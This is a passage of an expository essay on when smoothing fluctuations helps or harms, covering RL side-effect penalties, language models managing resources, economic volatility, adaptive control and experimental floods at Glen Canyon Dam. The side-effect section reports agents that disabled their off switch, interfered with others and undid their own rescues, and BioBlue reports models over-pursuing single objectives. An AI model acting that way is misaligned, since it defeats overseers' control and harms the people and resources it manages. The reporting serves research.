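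Supporters answer that surprise depends on what the organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an organism's states, *H*[*S*], from its long-term surprise given its model of the world, *H*[*S*|*m*]. Suppose an animal's model gives a 99% chance of light at any moment and a 1% chance of darkness. In a permanently dark room, *H*[*S*] is zero because nothing changes. But each moment of darkness has a surprise of log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits for a moment of light, so the animal will leave. Evolution could have supplied some of these expectations, such as never being short of water. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar argument and adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

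This answers the objection, but low fluctuation by itself now explains very little, because the animal leaves the room on the basis of a model that specifies where it ought to be. Supporters also disagree about how to explain why agents leave. One of them suggested that agents optimistically believe there is something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be "optimistic" in the same sense, since it too expects to end up in its usual state.

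The reply doesn't apply to agents like those of Berseth and colleagues, which start most runs with no fixed expectations and learn what is normal from recent experience. The longer such an agent stayed in a dark room, the more familiar the room would become. Designers can supply expectations, though. When the researchers combined the surprise reward with a reward for walking and started the agent's memory with eight recorded walks, the humanoid learned faster and fell less often. A lake manager faces the same choice between keeping the lake as it has recently been and keeping it within a range that there is good reason to think is healthy.

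### Penalties for side effects

Some designers want an agent to leave its surroundings alone while it does a job. An agent that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore studied a general penalty on change. At each step the agent receives

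*r* − β*d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world, *s*′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, *d* measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested a case where something else does, using a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent can reach its own target just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent is penalised when the person eats it. Under two of the three measures of difference they tried, agents learned to take the sushi off the belt. They call this *interference*. A forest agency penalised for every change from the forest it took over would have a similar reason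 to put out mild fires.

An *inaction baseline* compares the world with what it would be if the agent had never acted. This solves the problem, because the person eats the sushi in that case too, but it creates another. In a second test, a vase on a moving belt will break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward of 50. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a difference for as long as it survives. Under most versions of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call *offsetting*.

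The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the world with what it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised for the rescue only once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. But a vase the agent has just placed on a belt is still intact, so the comparison must also cover what would happen later in both cases to catch the delayed damage. With that addition, agents behaved well in both tests under all the measures.

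The choice of measure also affects what the agent does. One measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, and gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures the fraction of possible states that the agent can no longer reach. Three vases, each either broken or intact, have eight possible arrangements. Breaking one vase rules out four of them, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three rules out seven, for a penalty of 0.875. In a third test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Under relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. Under the first measure, it pushed the box into a corner whichever baseline was used.

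The stepwise baseline still doesn't penalise damage that inaction would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash and spill the coffee anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They also found that, with the inaction baseline, agents disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only lost possibilities, but not when it counted new ones too. However, counting new possibilities also discourages the agent from making improvements.

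These tests are reliable evidence that a particular penalty can create a bad incentive, because the worlds are so small that researchers can see every alternative the agent had. They don't show how often the problem would arise in a real forest or factory. The agents also had a perfect simulator, which real managers lack, for working out what would have happened if they had done nothing.

### Keeping a quantity in balance

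Many real tasks require keeping a quantity near a target, where too much is as bad as too little. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), agents had to keep several internal levels near their targets by moving around a grid of resources. An agent that stayed beside a rich source of one resource could correct that level while the others ran down. Imbalance had more drastic consequences in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it, and the run ended if either agent's energy fell below −1. In this task, keeping energy within its range is part of the goal, not a proxy for it.

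More recently, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave such tasks to two language models, asking them to manage a renewable resource, to keep one or more quantities near a target, and to divide effort between objectives with diminishing returns. The models understood the objectives and often did well for many steps. Then they tended to ignore the targets, to pursue a single objective at the expense of the others, or to repeat their earlier actions in pointless swings. On the resource task, one model let the resource build up and then harvested too little, while the other harvested so much that it impaired regrowth, though it never used up the resource.

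Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble an optimiser running out of control rather than mere confusion. They may be right, but a model that copies its own recent actions could also drift to an extreme without pursuing any goal, and its actions alone would not distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the results make it less likely that telling an agent the right level is enough to make it hold that level. They cover only two models, both from before September 2025, so they provide little evidence about what newer systems can do.

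*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced three scenarios, one of them a fishery, to test whether groups of models can share a resource. When *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the fishery test, groups passed if any fish remained after twelve months. Groups running GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 passed. Those running GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or any of the Llama models usually took more than 70% of the fish in their first harvest, and the stock lasted a month or two. Groups that took less than 50% in their first harvest could survive the year. The test therefore measures restraint much more than smoothing. Passing it is also a weak sign of resilience, because a collapsing stock can last much longer than a year, as the logistic fishery did under the fixed catch.

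An agent's restraint may also depend on its instructions. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) argues that language models generally choose to protect life in obvious dilemmas, but that the same model may destroy a poorly understood living system when it must meet a quota or treat one metric as its only objective.

The logistic fishery could test the effect of a penalty on fluctuation more directly. Suppose an agent chooses between the fixed catch of 120 and the 20% rule, and is scored on the average catch minus 0.2 times the variance. The fixed catch has no variance and scores 120. The 20% rule has about the same average but a variance of about 27, so it scores about 115. With the random shocks assumed earlier, the stock under the fixed catch would collapse less than once in a thousand years on average, so an agent trained on runs of a few decades would rarely encounter a collapse and would learn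 to prefer the fixed catch. Researchers could then test the agent with a shock like the disease described earlier, which the fishery survived only under the 20% rule.

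## When smoothing helps, and how to measure without suppressing the signal

An agent that learned to prefer the fixed catch would be wrong because the fixed catch gives that fishery a threshold. Preferring steadiness can be right where smoothing creates no such danger. Suppose a benefit equals the square root of some quantity. If the quantity alternates between 4 and 16, the benefit alternates between 2 and 4 and averages 3. If the quantity stays at its average of 10, the benefit is 3.16.

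In general, if a quantity has mean μ and variance σ², a benefit *f* that depends on it averages roughly

E[*f*(*x*)] ≈ *f*(μ) + ½*f*″(μ)σ².

When each extra unit adds less than the one before, the second derivative *f*″ is negative and *f* is *concave*. Variance lowers the average of a concave benefit, and large swings cause most of the loss. Halving the swing in the example, so that the quantity alternates between 7 and 13, reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.04.

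Smoothing instead lowers the average result when each extra unit adds more than the one before. Suppose the sand that a river can lift rises with the cube of its flow. A flow that alternates between 4 and 16 then lifts about twice as much sand, on average, as a steady flow of 10. People who want steady power from the river could therefore have good reason to smooth its flow, while people who want the river to build beaches could have good reason to object.

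### Steadiness and unemployment

The direct gain from steadiness looks tiny for a whole economy. The economist Robert Lucas calculated that a typical consumer would give up at most 0.05% of consumption to eliminate economic fluctuations. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the loss is half the variance of consumption around its trend, so his figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3%.

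Lucas assumed that removing the fluctuations would leave average output unchanged. *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2019) disputes this, using an analogy of Milton Friedman's. Output is like an elastic string glued lightly to the underside of a board, which represents the most the economy can produce. Recessions pluck the string downwards at random. Since the string can never rise above the board, preventing the plucks raises average output.

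If recessions work like this, a deep recession should lead to a large recovery, but the size of a recovery should not predict the size of the next recession. Dupraz and colleagues found this pattern in American unemployment from 1948 to early 2020. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in a recession, it fell an extra 1.12 points in the recovery, on average. The size of a recovery did not significantly predict the size of the next recession.

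In their model, employers rarely cut wages, so good shocks mostly raise wages while bad ones mostly raise unemployment. Removing all economy-wide shocks lowers average unemployment from 5.7% to 3.8%. This is worth between 0.65% and 1.2% of consumption, depending on how much people value the free time that comes with unemployment. The lower figure is thirteen times Lucas's estimate.

No government could remove every shock, so these figures are an upper limit. Raising the central bank's inflation target from 2% to 4% is another remedy in the model. It lowers average unemployment to 3.9% because inflation reduces the real value of wages that employers will not cut. This result assumes that workers don't respond by demanding larger raises.

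The same data are evidence against one version of the claim that calm periods lead to worse trouble later. Other economists had argued that weak firms and badly matched jobs accumulate during a long expansion, like underbrush in an unburned forest. Dupraz and colleagues found no sign of this. The long expansions of 1961–68, 1982–89 and 1992–2000 preceded fairly mild recessions, while the largest rise in unemployment, which began in 2006, followed an expansion of only 40 months. But the data cover only about ten cycles, and the length of an expansion is a crude measure of calm. By 2006, for example, the Great Moderation had lasted two decades, despite two recessions.

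### Steadiness and growth

*Cross-Country Evidence on the Link Between Volatility and Growth* (Ramey and Ramey, 1995) compared 92 countries between 1962 and 1985. For each extra percentage point of volatility (the standard deviation of yearly growth), average growth was 0.15 points lower. Among 24 mostly rich countries, a negative link appeared only with controls for differences such as initial income, which matters because countries that start poorer tend to grow faster. With these controls, each extra point of volatility was associated with growth 0.21 points lower among the 92 countries and 0.39 points lower among the 24.

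The link is less certain in the large sample than these figures suggest. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero when Ramey and Ramey forecast each country's growth separately, or when they used only changes within each country over time. In the small sample, it was distinguishable from zero in both cases.

Ramey and Ramey also divided volatility into a predictable part, which could have been forecast from past data, and an unpredictable part. In the small sample, unpredictable volatility went with slower growth and predictable volatility with faster growth, though the second estimate was less certain. They suggest that surprises do harm because firms must commit to plans in advance. If they are right, many smoothing rules would not help growth, because a rule that reacts only to past readings leaves the forecast error unchanged. A government may do more good by avoiding surprises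 of its own. In both samples, unexpected changes in government spending went with more volatile output, although this doesn't show which caused the other.

*Are Average Growth Rate and Volatility Related?* reports that Ramey and Ramey's finding depends on which countries are in the sample and how growth is measured. Ramey and Ramey used changes in the logarithm of output. If an economy doubles one year and halves the next, its growth averages 25% a year, but its log growth averages zero. Average log growth is generally lower than average ordinary growth by about half the variance. Around a volatility of 6%, each extra point of volatility therefore lowers log growth by about 0.06 points relative to ordinary growth, which is more than a third of the link in the simple comparison of 92 countries.

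This objection weakens the claim that volatility leads firms to plan badly, because part of the link is only arithmetic. But an economy that doubles and then halves is no richer than before, so log growth is a fair measure of where a country ends up.

Researchers also disagree about whether volatility reduces investment. Ramey and Ramey found no sign that volatility slows growth by reducing total investment. Aizenman and Marion (1996), in *Volatility and the Investment Response*, separated private from public investment in developing countries and found that private investment was lower where volatility was higher. Public investment was sometimes higher there, which hid the pattern in the total.

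There are also reasons to expect volatile countries to grow faster. The economist Fischer Black argued that countries may have to choose between risky methods of production with high average returns and safe ones with low returns. Suppose one country grows by 2% every year, while another lends more freely, grows by 4% a year for nine years and shrinks by 8% in a crisis in the tenth year. After ten years the first economy is 22% larger and the second 31% larger. A regulator who prevented the crisis by preventing the lending would have left the second country poorer.

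An earlier study of 47 countries, by Roger Kormendi and Philip Meguire, found faster growth where output was more volatile. Ramey and Ramey suggest that this result reflected the predictable part of volatility. *Volatility and Growth* again found a negative link between volatility and growth, but examined whether crises rather than ordinary fluctuations account for it. These studies give governments a reason to avoid surprises and severe crises, but they don't show that a country grows faster whenever its output becomes steadier.

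### Conditions for smoothing to pay

Whether smoothing is worthwhile depends first on how far away the threshold is. In the first lake, carrying 60% of each deviation forward cut the variance of the yearly change by 0.75. Suppose people value each unit of that reduction at *q* a year, and a year below the threshold costs them *L*. With the threshold 3 units below the normal level, the rule raises the chance of being below it by 0.69 percentage points a year. It is therefore worth having only if

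0.75*q* > 0.0069*L*,

so *L* must be less than about 110 times *q*. If the threshold is 6 units below the normal level, *L* can be as much as 950,000 times *q*. The same rule could be reckless in one lake and harmless in another.

The calculation assumes that the fluctuations have no useful effect, unlike the mild fires in the invented forest. So before reducing a system's fluctuations, a manager should find out what they remove, carry or keep in balance.

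Smoothing may also lead people to take more risk. If it cuts the expected loss per house, or per dollar lent, by a share *s*, total losses still fall as long as exposure grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *s*). For the town with the levee, that limit was 1.9. When measured risk halved, the investment banks that Adrian and Shin studied could have doubled their leverage before losing the whole benefit, but the estimates imply that they raised it by only 30% to 40%. That would leave a bank with about a third less risk than before, if it measured the risk correctly.

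To help, smoothing must also steady the system, not just the reading. The lake manager who used the snow survey offset the effect of the rain, so the lake was steadier for people on the shore. The fund averaged its returns, but its investors still had the same gains and losses. One can check for this difference by taking a second measurement that the manager does not control, such as the price at which a fund's assets sell, and seeing whether it also varies less.

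Heating a house passes all these tests. The temperature is usually far from any level that would do lasting damage, cold spells indoors serve no purpose, warmth seldom leads the family to take risks, and the heating warms the rooms themselves, not just the thermometer.

### Limits in place of a variance target

Where smoothing is dangerous, Carpenter and colleagues recommend that managers define a safe operating space by setting limits on the state of the system, then let it vary freely within them. Most traditional methods of control instead aim for a particular average or variance.

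In the logistic fishery, the authority could keep the fixed catch of 120 but close the fishery whenever the stock is below 500. If a disease cuts the stock to 350, two closed years bring it back to about 588 and fishing resumes. The fleet loses 240 fish, compared with the 220 or so it would lose under the 20% rule before the catch fully recovered, but its catch is perfectly steady in ordinary years. Like suspending the cap on quota changes, closing the fishery when the stock is low removes the threshold that made the fixed catch dangerous.

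The main drawback of a limit is that people tend to operate close to it. Carpenter and colleagues observe that authorities hold pollutants near their caps because they balance industry's profits against public risk. A lake just inside its limit has little protection against a bad year, so the average needs a safety margin. If yearly deviations are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average must be 2.33σ from the limit to keep the yearly chance of crossing it at 1%.

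This margin gives the manager a better incentive than a target for short-term variance does, because she would benefit from reducing the total variance but not from turning fast swings into slow ones. Carrying deviations forward in the first lake raised σ from 1 to 1.25, so the manager would have to increase her margin from 2.3 to 2.9 units. Removing the carry-over in the second lake cut σ from 2.3 to 1, so its manager could more than halve her margin.

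A limit only protects a system against a known threshold. Carpenter and colleagues concede that it is easier to prepare a system for familiar disturbances than for new ones, and they advise managers to keep observing the system even while it stays within its limits.

### Variance at several time scales

A dashboard could also show slow variance next to fast variance. For the two lakes, adding even one figure changes how we judge the managers.

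| | Variance of yearly change, before and after control | Variance of ten-year averages, before and after control |
|---|---|---|
| First lake, adding 60% carry-over | 2.00 → 1.25 | 0.10 → 0.51 |
| Second lake, removing 90% carry-over | 1.05 → 2.00 | 3.83 → 0.10 |

The second figure is easy to calculate, but estimating it well takes a very long record. Thirty years of data contain only three separate ten-year averages. If these are roughly normal and independent, there is a one-in-ten chance that the variance calculated from them is less than a twentieth of the true variance or more than three times it. A manager could easily go a whole career without noticing a fivefold increase like the one in the first lake.

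An authority that already tests its rules on a computer model, as the halibut commission does, can simulate thousands of years and report the slow variance in the results. The figure is only as good as the model, and the euro-area and American models showed how much such results can vary. But it would at least reveal a rule that looks steady from year to year because it has made the slow swings larger.

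### Effort beside the signal

Steadying a signal moves information about the disturbances into the control effort, so a manager should report the effort next to the signal. She usually has the figures already, such as fuel bills or purchase records. They need some interpretation, as the Swiss National Bank's purchases did, because effort can fall when the pressure eases, when people trust a promise, or when the manager gives up.

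Publishing the effort can also do harm. If a central bank is selling its reserves to hold up its currency, speculators could tell from a daily count when it was about to run out. The bank could report to a supervisor at once and to the public later, though outsiders would then have to rely on the supervisor.

A more useful figure would be the risk if the manager stopped intervening. In the lake that pollution was slowing down, that risk was nearly twenty times the risk under control. To calculate it, she has to know how the lake would behave without her, and she can't learn that from her records if she has always offset the same share of each deviation.

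### Disturbing a system to learn about it

She can find out by varying her releases on purpose. Suppose her usual rule removes all carry-over, so that only a yearly shock of variance σ² remains. In year *t* she releases an extra amount *p*(*t*), which she chooses without looking at the lake's level. If one unit of release moves the level by *b*, comparing the extra releases with the levels that follow gives an estimate of *b* with a standard error of

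σ / √(Σ*p*²).

The extra releases also add *b*²Σ*p*² to the sum of squared deviations, so a more precise estimate requires more variance. With σ and *b* both equal to 1, a standard error of 0.2 requires Σ*p*² to be 25. She could reach this with releases of plus or minus 1 unit for 25 years, or with a single release of 5 units. Both add 25 to the sum, but the single release is much faster. It is also much more dangerous if there is a threshold 3 units away.

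In control theory, *dual control* means choosing actions both to steer a system and to learn about it. A controller that only steers will keep the signal steadier at first, but it may do worse later because it has less information about the system.

The danger is greatest for an *adaptive* controller, which keeps re-estimating how the system works and adjusting its rule. Suppose 0.9 of each deviation carries over to the next step and each unit of correction moves the system by one unit, so the controller should offset 0.9 of each deviation. Outside shocks are rare, and the controller gives old data less and less weight because the system might change. Once it has calmed the system, the new data contain little except sensor noise, and the older, informative data lose their influence. Its estimates begin to drift, but performance still looks fine because almost any rule seems to work when there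 is nothing to correct.

If the controller comes to subtract twice each deviation, the next deviation is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 times the last. The deviation then changes sign and grows by 10% at each step, so one of 0.01 exceeds 1 in size after 49 steps. These large swings provide good data again, so the controller relearns the correct rule and the system settles, until the controller starts to forget the rule again. Engineers call such episodes *bursting*.

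A small, continual disturbance prevents bursting by keeping the data informative. Alternatively, the designer can stop the controller from updating its estimates while the signal is quiet, or restrict it to rules known to be safe. Neither adds variance, but the controller may fail to detect that the system has changed.

An agency that cuts its monitoring after some calm years loses information in a similar way. But a fishery may not survive the burst from which its managers would relearn what they forgot.

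### Experimental floods at Glen Canyon Dam

American agencies have deliberately disturbed the Colorado River at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *High-Flow Experiments on the Colorado River*, the river's flow used to vary widely and carried enough sediment to maintain sandbars throughout the Grand Canyon. People camp on these sandbars, and the sand protects archaeological sites from erosion. Since the dam was completed in 1963, the river has lost its large spring floods and little sediment has reached the canyon. Releases for electricity have also increased the daily fluctuations in flow, and the sandbars have eroded.

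In a high-flow experiment, operators release between 31,500 and 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for a few days. The release is about half the size of an average spring flood before the dam, and much shorter. The water lifts sand from the riverbed and leaves some of it on sandbars. Ordinary flows then wear the sandbars away, so the U.S. Geological Survey considers repeated floods necessary.

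High water works only if the riverbed holds a large amount of fairly fine sand, according to slides from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), the federal agency that runs the dam. The sand has to come from tributaries below the dam, such as the Paria River, and the total supply is less than 5% of what it was before the dam.

The first three floods, in 1996, 2004 and 2008, had mixed results. They brought back one part of the river's old variation, but not everything that had depended on it. A summary by Grand Canyon River Guides (2011) reports that by 2009, 10 of 20 sandbars were at least as large as they had been before the first flood. But the floods carried more sand downstream than they left on the banks. Spring floods helped the rainbow trout, but the floods had no measurable benefit for the humpback chub, a threatened native fish.

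Since 2012, a flood has been due whenever the tributaries have delivered enough sand. *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management* (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026) compares two periods under this system (LTEMP is the dam's long-term management plan, adopted partway through). From 2012 to 2016, conditions met the trigger for a flood five times, and operators carried out four. The bars generally gained more sand in the floods than they lost in between. From 2017 to 2025, conditions again met the trigger five times, but operators carried out only two floods, and erosion generally exceeded the gains. The floods still enlarged the bars at about 60% of sites and caused net erosion at only about 10%.

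These preliminary results support frequent floods, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because nobody chose at random which triggers to act on and the dam's other releases differed from year to year. Grams, Kaplinski and colleagues (2026), in *Riverbed and Sandbar Response to Glen Canyon Dam Operations and High-Flow Experiments*, found that sustained high releases scour sand from long stretches of the river. They judged sand management sustainable in periods that combined several floods with normal reservoir operations.

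The scientists measure the sand supply in the river as well as the size of the sandbars. Topping and colleagues compare the supply to a bank account and the sandbars to spending. A flood can build impressive bars by using up sand that the river will not replace, so management counts as sustainable only if neither measure declines over several years. Recently the supply has been growing in three of five river segments, while the sand in the higher parts of the bars has been shrinking in three of five. Waiting does not save all of the new sand for a later flood, because the river carries more of it away as it accumulates on the bed. Topping and colleagues add that the lack of floods has hampered learning, a problem that dual control is meant to avoid.

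In *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River*, Grams, Topping and colleagues (2025) found that the most recent flood they evaluated, in April 2023, built sandbars at least as well as floods under the standard procedure. That flood followed unusually low winter releases. The bars have since eroded. In February 2026, Topping and colleagues expected the river to have enough sand for another flood that spring, but they listed low reservoir levels as an open question. The combined contents of Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream, are at their lowest since before Lake Powell began to fill, according to the Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*.

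Disturbances can also be expensive. In another experiment at the dam, operators released cold water to stop smallmouth bass, which prey on the chub, from breeding. This water comes from deep in the reservoir, where there are no turbines, so the dam generates less power (Fortune, 2026). Replacing the power cost $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, according to a Bureau of Reclamation (2026) meeting summary, which is marked as AI-generated and possibly containing errors. In the summer of 2026, officials decided against another cold release that year because of "significant hydropower generation concerns" (Newsday, 2026). Grams and colleagues think the floods could still maintain the sandbars in a long drought, but probably only with substantial changes in how the dam operates.
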